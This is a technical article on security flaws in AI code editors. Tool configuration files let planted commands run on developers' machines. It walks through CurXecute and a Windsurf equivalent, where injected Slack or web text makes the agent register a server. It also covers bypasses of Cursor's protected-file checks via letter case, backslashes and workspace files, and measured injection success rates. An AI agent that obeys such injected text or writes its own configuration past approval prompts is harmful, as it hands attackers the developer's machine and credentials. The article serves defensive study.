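# Code execution through tool configuration files in AI code editors

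## How a configuration file starts a program in an AI code editor

Code execution through tool configuration files is a class of security flaw in AI code editors and similar command-line programs. These programs read small text files that name other programs to start, so anyone who controls such a file can choose a command that runs on a developer's computer. From August 2025 to late 2026, security researchers disclosed a series of these flaws in Cursor, GitHub Copilot in Visual Studio Code (VS Code), Claude Code, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI and similar products. Vendors fixed some of them and declined to treat others as flaws.

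### Coding agents and tool servers

A coding agent is a language model inside an editor or terminal program that can read and write files and run commands. The model only produces text, so the surrounding program, called the client, carries out the actions it requests, such as opening a file, saving an edit or running the tests. The client then returns the result to the model, which picks the next step. Cursor and Microsoft's VS Code are full editors, and Copilot is GitHub's agent inside VS Code. Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI run mainly in a terminal. According to *Approve Once, Exploit Forever*, an analysis by the security company Mindgard, such agents act on the developer's machine with the developer's permissions.

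Developers often want an agent to reach more than source files, such as a database, an issue tracker or a web browser. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is the open standard for connecting agents to these. A tool server is a program that offers tools over MCP. The client requests a list of tools from the server, gives the list to the model, and passes the model's calls on to the server. Some tool servers run on a remote machine, and the client needs only a web address to reach them. Others run locally. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body for agent standards, MCP was originally designed for local use, with one application, such as Claude Desktop, exchanging messages with a server process on the same computer.

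A local server must be running before anything can connect to it. The client starts the server using a command line from a tool configuration file.

### One entry, field by field

The entry below follows the format in Cursor's reference page, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)*. The entry only creates an empty file.

```json
{
  "mcpServers": {
    "example": {
      "type": "stdio",
      "command": "touch",
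      "args": ["/tmp/server-was-started"],
      "env": { "LANG": "C" }
    }
  }
}
```

The name, `example`, is a label. The `type` field selects the connection method. Its value here, `stdio`, means standard input and output, the two text channels an operating system gives every process. `command` names the program to start, by its full path or by a name the system can find. Typical values are `npx`, `node`, `python` and `docker`. `args` holds the program's arguments, and `env` sets environment variables, which developers mostly use to pass an API key to the server. Cursor also accepts `envFile`, which loads variables from a separate file.

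`touch` is an ordinary utility on macOS and Linux that creates an empty file if none of that name exists. It is no tool server and cannot speak MCP. But the client cannot learn this from the entry, because none of Cursor's fields carries a signature or a fingerprint of the program. It finds out by running the command:

1. The client reads the configuration file and finds the entry.
2. It launches `touch` as a subprocess with the given argument. The empty file now exists.
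3. It writes a first message to the process's standard input and waits for a reply on standard output. The messages are JSON-RPC, a plain-text format for requests and responses, one per line.
4. A real server would answer, and the client would then ask for its list of tools.
5. With that list in hand, the model could call a tool.

Here the sequence stops after the second step. `touch` creates the file and exits, so the client has nothing to connect to. The developer may see an error message about a failed server, but the file still exists.

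Steps 3 and 4 changed in 2026. Until then, the client and server opened with a handshake. The Model Context Protocol (2026) revision of 28 July removed it, and each request now carries its own version information. Step 2 did not change. Under the specification's stdio method, the client launches the server as a subprocess and should restart it if it exits unexpectedly. A client that follows this advice could run a short-lived command more than once, although Claude Code does not retry a local server whose first connection fails.

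The steps come in this order because the agent can discover a server's tools only once the server is running, as Microsoft explains in VS Code's tutorial *Extending agents with MCP servers*. The tutorial also tells users to treat local servers as code that can run on their machine. Cursor by default asks the user before the agent uses an MCP tool, but it asks at step 5, too late to stop a command that does its damage in step 2. *TrustFall*, a study of four command-line agents by the security firm Adversa AI, reports the same order in Claude Code, where the command runs when the server starts, before the model has reasoned about anything.

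The new process has the user's full rights. Adversa AI found that it is neither sandboxed nor confined to the project folder, so it can read SSH keys, cloud credentials and the source code of unrelated projects. The US National Security Agency's report *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) lists arbitrary code execution among the high-severity flaws that can easily arise around the protocol. Microsoft's *MCP configuration reference* for VS Code describes an optional sandbox for local servers on macOS and Linux, which limits their access to files and the network. But the setting that turns it on, `sandboxEnabled`, is a field in the server's own entry, so an attacker who writes the entry can leave it out.

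Reading the entry does not always reveal what will run. One of Cursor's own examples starts `python` with the path of a script inside the project, so anyone who later edits the script changes the server's behaviour without changing the configuration file. An entry can also contain the entire program, since interpreters such as `python` and `node` accept code as an argument, which leaves no separate script to review. Even an entry for a remote server can run a local command. In Claude Code, the `headersHelper` field contains a shell command that the client runs each time it connects, to produce login headers.

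### Project files and user files

Clients look for these entries in project-scope and user-scope files. Project-scope files are in the repository, the shared folder of source code, and the repository's contributors control them. User-scope files are in the developer's home directory, abbreviated `~`, or in the editor's personal profile.

| Client | File | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | `.cursor/mcp.json` | Project |
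| Cursor | `~/.cursor/mcp.json` | User |
| VS Code | `.vscode/mcp.json` | Project |
| VS Code | `.mcp.json` | Project |
| VS Code | `mcp.json` in the user profile | User |
| VS Code | `~/.copilot/mcp-config.json` | User |
| Claude Code | `.mcp.json` | Project |
| Claude Code | `~/.claude.json` | User |
| Codex CLI | `.codex/config.toml` | Project |
| Gemini CLI | `.gemini/settings.json` | Project |

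The locations for Cursor, VS Code and Claude Code come from the vendors' current documentation, and Mindgard names the two project files for Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. Claude Code also has a "local" scope for servers that one developer uses in one project. Despite the scope's name, Claude Code stores its configuration in `~/.claude.json`, outside the repository.

Vendors intend the project files to be shared. Cursor's help page *MCP integrations* advises developers to commit `.cursor/mcp.json` to git so that teammates get the same tools, and Anthropic gives the same advice for `.mcp.json`. Sharing the file saves new team members from setting up servers by hand, but it also puts a command written by one contributor on every colleague's computer when they next update their copy of the code.

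If a project file and a user file both define a server with the same name, Cursor and Claude Code give priority to the project's version. A contributor who knows the name of a colleague's personal server can therefore use that name in the project file to run a different command. Claude Code and VS Code both read `.mcp.json`, so a single committed file can configure two products with different rules for prompting the user.

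Besides tool servers, a repository can configure hooks, which are commands that the agent program runs automatically at a set event, such as the start of a session or the moment before a tool call. GitHub (2026) presented hooks in VS Code's February 2026 release as a way to enforce policies and block commands before they execute. For an attacker, a hook is simpler than a tool server because it involves no protocol. Some of the files in the table also hold general settings. Mindgard points out that a project's `.codex/config.toml` can influence Codex CLI's sandbox mode and its approval policy, which determines how often the program prompts the user for approval.

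### Trust prompts and approval prompts

Clients show the user two kinds of prompt before a file takes effect. When the user first opens a folder, the client shows a trust prompt to ask whether they trust it. The client uses an approval prompt to ask about one specific action, such as starting a server or editing a file.

VS Code's *Workspace Trust* is a well-documented example of the first kind. An unfamiliar folder opens in Restricted Mode, which disables agents and disables or limits the terminal, automated tasks, debugging, extensions and some project settings. The user can still read and edit the code. By default, VS Code now shows a banner instead of an opening dialog, and the folder stays restricted until the user trusts it. Trusting a parent folder also trusts everything below it, including repositories the user adds later.

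Approval prompts are narrower in scope, and users can reduce how many they see. VS Code's *Manage approvals and permissions* describes approvals that apply once, last for a session or persist after a restart. It also describes a permission level at which a second language model evaluates each call and the user is asked only about the doubtful ones, and another, "Allow all", at which every call runs without a prompt. A saved approval can become a risk if the approved item later changes.

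Whether a tool server needs its own approval to start, beyond the user's trust in the folder, depends on the client and has changed over time. In an older help page for VS Code, Microsoft described a separate dialog that appeared whenever someone added a server to the workspace or changed its configuration. According to the current VS Code security guidance, servers in `.vscode/mcp.json` and `.mcp.json` inherit the trust that the user gave the folder and can start without a separate prompt. Claude Code asks for approval of project servers in interactive sessions. In non-interactive runs, which companies use for automated jobs, it cannot show that prompt and loads the servers without asking.

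These questions protect the user only if nothing runs before the answer. Pre-trust execution, in which a repository's command runs before the user has answered the trust prompt, was already a problem in editors before they contained agents. A repository could always carry build tasks, or settings with the path of a program to run, and VS Code introduced Workspace Trust in version 1.57 to restrict these. The Hacker News' *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* (2026), drawing on research by the company Sonar, reports that the trust dialog could be bypassed in VS Code before 1.63.1 (CVE-2021-43891) and in JetBrains' editors before 2021.3.1 (CVE-2022-24346). Sonar recognised the same kind of bypass in Claude Code.

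The labels in brackets are CVE numbers, public identifiers for disclosed flaws, in which the first figure is a year. Many flaws also receive a score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), where 10 is the most severe. The score does not measure how many people a flaw has harmed. A 2026 flaw in the agent goose, which let a repository's Git settings run a command, scored 7.0.

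### Two routes to the file

To exploit any of this, an attacker must get a command into a configuration file on someone else's computer. In most disclosed cases, the attacker does this in one of two ways.

In the first, the agent writes the file. The attacker uses prompt injection, placing text in material the agent reads so that the model follows it as if it were the user's instruction. The material can be a web page, a bug report, a chat message that arrives through a tool server, or a comment in the source code. Microsoft acknowledges in its Workspace Trust documentation that an agent could pull any file into its context and that any file could in theory carry such an attack. GitHub's *Safeguarding VS Code against prompt injections* reports that a security researcher found several ways to trick the model into a malicious action without the user's confirmation. If the agent may edit files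 freely, the injected text can make it add an entry like the one above. The attack then depends on the client auto-applying the change, which means putting the new configuration into effect because the file has changed, without a new decision by the user. CurXecute, a flaw in Cursor, worked along these lines.

An attacker using this route doesn't need access to the repository, only a place to leave text that the agent will read. One defence is to require the user's approval before the agent changes the configuration file. VS Code does this for sensitive files, but Microsoft warns that the check may not stop changes made through terminal commands and other tools.

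In the second case, the repository supplies the file, and no one has to deceive the model. The entry may already be there when the developer first downloads the project, in which case the trust prompt is the main obstacle, or it may be added later. Mindgard describes a developer who trusts a harmless repository, pulls the latest changes months afterwards and opens the agent, which runs whatever command is now in the file. The commit could come from a colleague's compromised laptop, a stolen access token or an innocuous-looking contribution that a reviewer approved. MCPoison, another flaw in Cursor, relied on this kind of change after approval.

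The routes can also combine. When a manipulated agent writes an entry into a project file, the entry shows up in version control as an ordinary edit. If the developer commits it with their other changes, the rest of the team receives it through the repository, from a colleague they have good reason to trust.

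## CurXecute: a message that made Cursor's agent register a tool server

CurXecute, or CVE-2025-54135, was a flaw in Cursor that let a stranger's Slack message run a command on a developer's computer. Aim Labs, Aim Security's research group, reported it to Cursor in July 2025. A month earlier, the group had disclosed EchoLeak, in which a single email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak any data the model had access to. *When Public Prompts Turn Into Local Shells* (Abu, 2025) describes Cursor as the obvious next candidate, since its tool servers bring in outside text and its agent runs with the developer's permissions.

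### From a Slack message to a running command

Two behaviours of Cursor made the attack possible. Cursor started any new entry in `~/.cursor/mcp.json`, the user-scope configuration file, as soon as it was added, without asking the user. It also saved the agent's suggested edits to disk before the user had accepted them. Early saving usually does little harm with ordinary source code, because the new code doesn't run until someone runs the program, and the editor can undo the change. But the client acts on a tool configuration file as soon as it changes, so a suggested edit can take effect before the user accepts it.

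Abu's demonstration went as follows:

1. The user connects a Slack tool server through Cursor's interface.
2. The attacker posts a message in a public Slack channel. Its text is meant for the model and asks it to improve `mcp.json`.
3. The user opens a new chat and asks the agent to summarise their Slack messages.
4. The agent calls the Slack server, and the attacker's message enters the model's context with all the others.
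5. The model follows the message and proposes an edit that adds a new server to `mcp.json`.
6. Cursor writes the edit to disk and shows it to the user as a suggestion.
7. Cursor finds the new entry and launches its command.
8. The user accepts or rejects the edit, but the command has already run.

The new entry, named `slack_summary`, used the command `touch` to create an empty file in the home directory. The demonstration ends with a listing of that directory, which shows the file even though the user approved nothing. Rejecting the edit could at best remove the entry from the configuration file, but it could not undo what the command had done.

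The victim only asked for a summary. An attacker probably needs a member's or guest's account to post in a company's internal Slack, which limits the number of possible attackers. But Abu points out that the attack would work through any tool server that handles outside content, such as those for issue trackers, customer support inboxes and search engines. Anyone on the internet can write to some of these.

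### Two accounts of the flaw

Cursor described a different file and a different flaw in its own advisory. GCVE's *Cursor Agent is vulnerable to prompt injection via MCP Special Files* (2025), an entry in a public vulnerability database, reproduces the CVE record, which is based on that advisory.

| | Aim Labs | Cursor |
|---|---|---|
| File | `~/.cursor/mcp.json` (user scope) | `.cursor/mcp.json` (project scope) |
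| Fault | Suggested edits reached the disk before the user accepted them, and new entries started at once | The agent needed approval to edit a dotfile, but not to create one |
| Possible if the file already exists | Yes | No |
| First fixed version | 1.3 | 1.3.9 |

According to the CVE record, Cursor let the agent write files in the project without approval, but required approval to change existing dotfiles (files or folders whose names start with a dot), which often hold sensitive configuration. Creating a new dotfile didn't require approval. If a project had no `.cursor/mcp.json`, the agent could create one with a server entry in it, and the user would see no approval prompt.

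A rule of this kind protects what a file already contains. That makes sense for a file whose loss or alteration would hurt the user, but merely creating a tool configuration file can cause harm. As a result, the rule gave some protection to teams that already kept such a file in their repository, but none to developers whose projects had never used a tool server.

The creation gap probably can't explain Aim Labs' demonstration. The configuration file there was in the home directory, outside the project, and presumably already existed because the user had just added the Slack server. The two accounts therefore seem to describe two ways of adding an entry to a configuration file, and Cursor handled both under one CVE number. Both depend on Cursor starting the server once the entry is there.

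Aim Labs and Cursor also disagreed about the cause of the flaw. Aim Security told The Hacker News (2025) that the core cause was the automatic start of new entries. Cursor's advisory, which SecurityWeek quotes, described a missing approval that an attacker could exploit if it were "chained with a separate prompt injection vulnerability". Under this description, the injection is a different problem with its own cause, and the fix belongs where the agent writes the file.

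The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) entry for the flaw, *CVE-2025-54135 Detail* (2025), lists two weakness types: operating-system command injection and the inclusion of functionality from an untrusted source. Command injection normally means that an attacker slips extra characters into a command that a program is assembling. The second type fits CurXecute better, since Cursor ran the command exactly as the file specified it, and the problem was that an outsider could choose that command.

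### Dates, versions and scores

Aim Labs reported the flaw privately on 7 July 2025, and Cursor merged a patch into its main code the next day. Users received the patch three weeks later in version 1.3, released on 29 July. They had three days to update before Abu published the report on 1 August and made the method public. The CVE record followed on 5 August.

The sources disagree about which versions are safe. Abu and The Hacker News give 1.3 as the fixed version, but the CVE record lists every version below 1.3.9 as affected. AhnLab, a South Korean security company, lists 1.2.1 and earlier as affected in its *Cursor Security Update Advisory (CVE-2025-54135)* and tells users to install 1.3.9. Cursor may have stopped the live edits in 1.3 and closed the creation gap in a later build, though none of these sources confirms this. It is safer for users to treat 1.3.9 as the first fixed version.

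The severity scores differ too. GitHub, which issued the CVE number, judged the attack difficult to carry out and assumed that the attacker already had some limited access. The CVE record lists a score of 8.6 for this assessment, the figure Abu also uses, but NVD's copy lists 8.5. The correct figure is 8.5, because the CVSS 3.1 formula produces 8.45 and the standard rounds up to one decimal place. NIST, the US standards institute that runs NVD, separately judged the attack easy, with no prior access needed, and scored it 9.8.

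Much of the difference between the 8.5 and 9.8 severity scores comes from how assessors treat conditions outside the attacker's control. The attack works only if the victim has connected a suitable tool server, asks the agent to read the right material, and uses a model that follows the instructions in the message. For this reason, the security company Tenable calls the severity dependent on context in *CVE-2025-54135, CVE-2025-54136*. The US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no known exploitation on the day the CVE record appeared. It also judged that attackers could not readily automate the attack, but that a successful one would give them total control.

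### Where the fix broke the chain

CurXecute depended on five steps: outside text reached the model, the model followed instructions in it, the agent proposed an edit, the agent wrote the edit to the file, and the client started the server. According to Cursor's advisory, the flaw was in the fourth step, where the agent could write the file without the user's approval. The fix evidently added an approval prompt there. Later tests by the company OX Security support this reading. Its *MCP Supply Chain Advisory* reports that Cursor requires at least one user action before its agent can edit the MCP configuration.

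The first three steps stayed the same. A Slack message still enters the model's context when the user asks for a summary, and the model may still follow it. Nakibly and Babo (2026) explain in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* that this is hard to fix because a language model receives its instructions and its data in the same stream of tokens, the units of text it processes, and can't reliably tell them apart. A patch to the editor can only limit what happens after the model follows a malicious message.

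An approval prompt gives an attentive user a good chance of catching the attack, because someone who asked for a summary of messages has reason to be suspicious of a request to change `mcp.json`. But the name `slack_summary` makes the new entry look like part of the task, and the user has to read the command to find out that it isn't.

The same kind of injection also allowed attacks that didn't need the tool configuration file, and Cursor blocked several of these in version 1.3 too. The Hacker News reports that researchers at Backslash got around Cursor's list of forbidden commands, for example by encoding a command or placing it in a script. Cursor replaced the list with one of permitted commands. Another company, HiddenLayer, hid instructions in a project's README file. When a user asked Cursor to download the project and set it up, the agent searched the workspace for keys and sent them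 to the attacker. HiddenLayer also combined two harmless tools, one for reading files and one for drawing diagrams, to send out a private SSH key.

Abu concludes that the pattern is intrinsic to agents and will return, so users need runtime protection even after patches. Aim Security sells such protection, which is a reason for some caution about the advice. But the prediction held up, as researchers later found several ways around Cursor's protection of sensitive files, and the whole sequence appeared again in Windsurf.

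### How often agents obey planted text

The importance of the approval prompt depends partly on how often a model follows injected instructions. In tests in mid-2025, models did so most of the time. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Your AI, My Shell*, tested Cursor 1.2.2, which predates the fix, and Copilot in VS Code 1.102. They placed their instructions in coding rule files, which developers often download to tell an agent how to write code in a particular language or framework. They wrote 314 instructions, each describing one hostile action from a public library of security tests, such as creating a user account. They then asked the agent to refactor a project according to the rules. Both editors were set to run commands without approval, and each test ran once.

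When Cursor chose the model, its agent carried out between 66.9% and 84.1% of the attacks, depending on the project. On one TypeScript project, Claude 4 Sonnet carried out 69.1% of the attacks in Cursor and 52.2% in Copilot, so the client made a considerable difference. Copilot with Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest rate, 41.1%. An automated scorer counted an attack as successful even if the agent ran only part of it. Liu and colleagues checked 339 results by hand, agreed with the scorer on 99.1%, and found that 89.6% of the successful attacks had run in full.

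CurXecute required the agent to write a file. The researchers also ran a similar test, in which they told the agent to put the hostile commands into a source file instead of running them in the terminal. The resulting code contained patterns from the attack in 277 of 314 cases (88.2%).

These figures are probably too high for a Slack message. An agent is supposed to follow a rule file, and the user's request pointed to it, whereas a chat message has no such authority. The wording also mattered a great deal. When the researchers removed most of the text that presented the command as a required part of the job, the number of successes in a set of 20 attacks fell to one in one version and zero in another.

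Models have since become much harder to fool with simple attacks. Nakibly and Babo searched about 143 million GitHub issues, pull requests and comments for text that the site hides from human readers but an agent receives. They found 43 real attacks and replayed them against five models current in late 2026. Each model received the item, a short description of its job and four mock tools, including one for shell commands. They counted an attack as successful only if the model performed the injected action with the hidden text present but not with it removed.

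Four of the five models never complied. The smallest and fastest, GPT-5.6 Luna, complied with 8 of the 43 attacks, or 19%. Claude Opus 5.5 gave no answer to 22 of the items, so in those cases the legitimate task failed along with the attack. Most of the attacks targeted agents that sort new issues or run in automated jobs, not editors. Each model gave only one response, so an attack that needed several steps could not be carried out.

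The attackers on GitHub had also not tested their texts repeatedly against these models. *IterInject* (2026), a method that rewrites an injection after each failure, illustrates how such persistence helps against Claude Code. The plain instruction fully succeeded on one of nine targets, and the optimised version on five. The optimised attacks got the agent to perform a transient action, such as running a shell command, on two of three targets. They only partially succeeded on the three targets that required writing or changing files, which CurXecute depended on. Nine targets are too few for a firm rate, but the file-writing step seems to have become harder than the others.

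*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition that collected about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios, 15 of them with coding agents. Success ranged from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants could see the conversation in advance, which a real attacker usually can't, but most scenarios required them to keep the attack out of the agent's final answer. Successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts, with no sign that participants were running out of ideas.

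At a rate of 0.5%, an attacker would need around 200 attempts for one success. That is a serious obstacle when the target is a single developer, but less so in a busy Slack channel, where each message can reach the agent of every colleague who asks for a summary and the attacker can post again the next day. The protection from a control outside the model, such as an approval prompt before the write, doesn't depend on this success rate.

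### The same path in Windsurf

In April 2026, nine months after Cursor merged its patch, the same sequence received a CVE number in another editor, Windsurf 1.9544.26. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-30615 Detail* (2026), hostile web content could cause Windsurf to change the local MCP configuration and register a tool server, whose command then ran without further action by the user.

OX Security found the flaw and describes the attack in *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains*. The victim visits the attacker's website and copies a prompt that looks legitimate. When Windsurf requests the page, the site returns different content that includes an instruction for the model. Windsurf then suggests a change to `mcp.json` and saves it without showing the user its contents. The new entry runs immediately. OX says the attack needs no user interaction, but this is true only after the victim has copied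 the prompt. Still, as in CurXecute, the victim never gets to decide on the configuration change.

OX rates the flaw critical, but *CVE-2026-30615* (2026), the entry from the Spanish cybersecurity institute INCIBE, lists a base score of 8.0, which CVSS classes as high. OX also lists all versions of Windsurf as affected. The status table in OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* lists Windsurf as "Reported" and three other products as "Patched".

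OX Security tried the same approach on Cursor, Claude Code, Gemini CLI and GitHub Copilot, and found that all four required at least one user action to allow the edit. The vendors therefore did not accept the finding as a vulnerability. OX objects that users can allow the edit without knowing its contents or purpose. A client that relies on a permission prompt must also recognise every write that should trigger it.

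## How Cursor's protection of sensitive files was evaded

Between August and November 2025, Cursor published six advisories about writes to sensitive files that should have triggered an approval prompt and didn't.

### Free edits with a list of exceptions

Cursor lets its agent edit most project files without approval, because asking before every edit would be tedious for the user. Only configuration files require approval. On its *Agent Security* page in October 2025, Cursor called such guardrails its "primary protection" while it worked on prompt injection itself. Edits still went to disk immediately, and Cursor recommended using version control to revert unwanted ones.

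This type of protection is a denylist, which permits everything except what it names. If a file is missing from the list, or the check doesn't match a file that is on it, the write goes ahead and the user gets no warning.

Cursor now publishes a list of paths that stay write-protected regardless of the user's sandbox settings. It covers the JSON files in `.cursor` and `.claude`, everything in `.vscode`, `.code-workspace` files, Git's hooks and configuration, and `.cursorignore`, which blocks the agent from accessing chosen files. Several of these were the subject of an advisory.

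### Files the rule did not cover

NVD's *CVE-2025-54130* (2025) describes the same gap as Cursor's own account of CurXecute. The agent needed approval to edit an existing dotfile but not to create one. Here the file is `.vscode/settings.json`, which holds a project's editor settings. Unlike a tool configuration file, it doesn't have to contain a command, but some settings hold the path of a program that the editor runs, such as the PHP program it uses to check code. An attacker who can change that path can make the editor run a different program. The Hacker News (2025) lists flaws of this kind in GitHub Copilot, Roo Code and Zed, which also left settings files open to the agent.

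The flaw affected versions below 1.3.9. GitHub's assessment in MITRE's *Cursor Agent is vulnerable prompt injection via Editor Special Files* (2025) gives it a severity score of 7.5, one point lower than CurXecute. The two assessments differ only in scope, which records whether the damage spreads beyond the vulnerable program. This difference is hard to justify, since in both cases the attacker's program runs with the user's full rights.

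Two months later, the same settings turned out to be reachable through another file. Cursor is built on VS Code, which can open several folders as one workspace and save the combination in a `.code-workspace` file with its own settings section. According to GCVE's *CVE-2025-61590* (2025), VS Code also creates an untitled file of this type automatically, and a manipulated agent could write to it. The flaw is listed there as a bypass of CVE-2025-54130. It affected Cursor versions 1.6 and below, and Cursor fixed it in 1.7.

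Cursor had protected one place the editor reads settings from but had missed workspace files such as `untitled.code-workspace`. A rule about dotfiles would not have caught this, because that name doesn't start with a dot.

### One file with two spellings

Other advisories concern files that Cursor did protect. Brett Gustafson, a researcher at the AI security company Lakera, found that the check distinguished capital from small letters, while macOS and Windows by default do not. Suppose the list contains `.cursor/mcp.json`, and an injected instruction gets the agent to write the harmless `touch` entry to `.Cursor/mcp.json` instead:

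1. Cursor compares the requested path with the list, character by character. `C` and `c` are different characters, so it finds no match.
2. It treats the path as an ordinary new file and skips the approval prompt.
3. It asks the operating system to open the path for writing.
4. The file system ignores the capital letter, finds the existing `.cursor` folder and opens the `mcp.json` inside it.
5. The new entry goes into the real configuration file.
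6. Cursor later loads `.cursor/mcp.json` and starts the server, and `touch` creates its empty file.

On a typical Linux system, the attack fails at step 4 because `.Cursor` is a separate folder from `.cursor`, and Cursor never looks there for configuration. The check compares text, but only the operating system can determine which file the text refers to, and this varies between machines.

GCVE's *CVE-2025-59944* (2025) lists versions up to 1.6.23 as affected. Gustafson's employer reports that adding a redundant `./`, which means "this folder", had the same effect as the capital letter. In version 1.7, Cursor began to normalise paths (reduce them to a standard form) and to ignore case when comparing them.

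Cursor's command-line agent had the same fault. GCVE's *CVE-2025-61593* (2025) reports that a manipulated agent could change its settings file, `.cursor/cli.json`, on systems that ignore case in file names. The record covers version 1.7 and below, so the editor's fix evidently did not cover the command-line program. When the record appeared on 3 October 2025, Cursor had fixed the source code but not released the fix. Geordie AI's *Technical Advisory* (2025) identifies the patched build as 2025.09.17-25b418f. If the build number starts with a date, Cursor had the fix about two weeks before it made the flaw public.

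Cursor's new normalisation was also incomplete. It detected redundant path elements written with forward slashes but not those written with backslashes, according to NVD's *CVE-2025-64107* (2025). Windows accepts both as separators, as the security company SentinelOne notes in its analysis of the flaw. An attacker who controlled the agent could therefore still overwrite protected files on Windows without a prompt. On the same day, 4 November, Cursor disclosed that several peculiarities of NTFS, the usual Windows file system, could also be used to bypass the protection, according to GCVE's *CVE-2025-64108* (2025). Version 2.0 fixed both flaws.

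| Flaw | What the protection missed | Affected versions | Fixed in | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-54130 | Creation of `.vscode/settings.json` | Below 1.3.9 | 1.3.9 | 7.5 |
| CVE-2025-61590 | `.code-workspace` files | 1.6 and below | 1.7 | 7.5 |
| CVE-2025-59944 | Letter case in the editor | 1.6.23 and below | 1.7 | 8.0 |
| CVE-2025-61593 | Letter case in the command-line agent | 1.7 and below | Build 25b418f | 7.1 |
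| CVE-2025-64107 | Backslashes on Windows | 1.7.52 and below | 2.0 | 8.8 |
| CVE-2025-64108 | NTFS path peculiarities | 1.7.44 and below | 2.0 | 8.8 |

GitHub assigned the scores. NIST rated the two letter-case flaws higher, at 9.8 and 8.8, as it had with CurXecute. CISA recorded no known exploitation of the three October flaws when Cursor disclosed them. In autumn 2026, EPSS, a statistical model that forecasts attacks, gave each flaw a roughly 0.4% to 0.5% chance of exploitation within 30 days.

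### Comparing files instead of names

The fix in version 1.7 still compared paths as text. It reproduced some of the operating system's rules for reading a path, and the November flaws came from rules it left out.

The client could check paths more reliably by using the operating system to identify the file each one leads to. Every file has an identifier that doesn't depend on its name. On macOS and Linux, it consists of the storage device's number and the file's number on that device, and Windows uses a similar pair. The client can open the requested path, get the file's identifier and compare it with that of each protected file. Every spelling of the path that reaches the file gives the same identifier, so the client's developers don't have to anticipate variations in capital letters, redundant dots or backslashes.

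Some of these attacks began by creating a new file, and a file has no identifier until it exists. One solution is for the client to create the file empty, check whether any protected path now leads to it, and write the contents only if none does. The client should also write using the file handle it already has open, in case the path has since changed to lead somewhere else. Symbolic links, which redirect to another file, can also make an approval prompt show the wrong destination.

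NVD's *CVE-2026-50549*, published in June 2026, describes a flaw in how Cursor checked file paths. If Cursor couldn't resolve a path, it fell back to the original path and wrote without approval, when it should have refused to write.

Comparing identifiers would have closed the letter-case and backslash gaps, but it would not have helped with `.code-workspace` files, which were unprotected even when accessed by their normal paths. It also would not have prevented CVE-2025-54130, where Cursor treated dotfiles as sensitive but exempted new ones.

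Such a list is hard to keep complete because the editor's vendor doesn't control all the programs that read the project. Git, an editor extension or another company's agent can introduce a new kind of file that can start commands. Cursor's published list covers the `.claude` folder, which belongs to Anthropic's agent, but not `.codex/config.toml` or `.gemini/settings.json`, which do a similar job for Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. Cursor's approval prompts may cover more files than the list does.

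Cursor deliberately leaves the folders for rules, commands, skills and agents inside `.cursor` writable, presumably because developers ask the agent to maintain them. But NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, written by the company's AI security testers, warns that rule files give an attacker a lasting influence over the agent and that skills can include scripts. Protecting configuration files also can't stop dangerous code in ordinary source files from running. Cursor warns that if a developer's tools reload the program whenever a file changes, the agent's code may run before anyone has reviewed it.

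### Other ways to protect the files

Gustafson's employer concludes that guardrails should judge the intent behind an action instead of the name of the file. But intent is much harder to establish than file identity. A second model judging intent would have to read material the attacker may have written, and could itself be misled. The letter-case flaw had a simple fix that required no judgement of intent. Which file the agent touches also matters a great deal when only one of the files can start programs.

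Cursor could instead switch to an allowlist, which would let the agent write without asking only to listed safe paths, such as the folders for source code and tests. It had already made this change for terminal commands in version 1.3. An allowlist for files would protect a new configuration file before the vendor knew about it, and an unfamiliar spelling of a path would cause an unnecessary prompt instead of letting the agent write without asking. The client would still need to resolve paths, because a path can start in a safe folder and lead out of it.

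The drawback is more approval prompts, because projects keep many harmless files outside their source folders and developers regularly ask agents to change them. NVIDIA warns that users who get frequent requests fall into the habit of approving them without reading them. As a compromise, it recommends letting agents freely access everything in the project except configuration files, and denying access elsewhere by default, with case-by-case approval. This limits the prompts but brings back the list of exceptions inside the project, where most of Cursor's gaps were.

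NVIDIA is much stricter about the configuration files themselves. It wants the agent to be unable to change them even with the user's approval, so that only the user can edit them, by hand. This removes the risk that someone approves a plausible-looking entry such as CurXecute's `slack_summary`. It is less convenient, because a developer who wants a new tool server would have to paste in the entry, but most people add servers rarely enough for this to be a reasonable trade. The code editor Zed applies the same principle to Git's folder. Its agent can't even request write access there, because it could otherwise create hooks that run outside the sandbox.

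A ban also has to cover every way of writing a file. The editor can inspect a request from its own editing tool, but not what a terminal command does once the agent has started it. NVIDIA therefore recommends that the operating system enforce the limits, so that they apply to every process in the sandbox.

Cursor introduced a sandbox of this kind in version 2.0. According to Cursor's *Agent Sandboxing* announcement, commands in the macOS version can read the file system but can write only to the open project and `/tmp`, the folder for temporary files. They have no network access, and the agent must ask the user before running anything outside these limits. A sandboxed command therefore cannot write to the user-scope `~/.cursor/mcp.json`. The project-scope file is inside the open project, so Cursor still needs its list of protected paths.

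Sandboxes also may not cover every component. Zed sandboxes its agent's terminal and web-fetching tools, but not the editor, extensions or tasks, and warns that its protection is sometimes weaker on Windows. According to NVIDIA, hooks and the commands that start tool servers often run outside the sandbox too. An agent confined to the project could then add a hook or server command to the project's configuration, and the client would run it with the user's full rights.

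Cursor's sandbox boundaries also had flaws in 2026, as INCIBE's *CVE-2026-26268* (2026) and NVD's June record show. Cursor fixed these in versions 2.5 and 3.0. NVIDIA recommends running the entire editor, and every hook and tool server it starts, in a sandbox, preferably a virtual machine, which has its own operating system kernel. A command from a configuration file could still run there, but it could access only the files and credentials the developer made available.

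## GitHub Copilot in VS Code: an agent that could switch off its own approval prompts

Most coding agents already have a tool for running terminal commands, so an attacker who controls the agent doesn't need a tool server. Usually only an approval prompt keeps the model from using the terminal tool freely. In the summer of 2025, Copilot's agent in VS Code could remove that prompt by editing a settings file, a flaw known as CVE-2025-53773.

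### One setting in a project file

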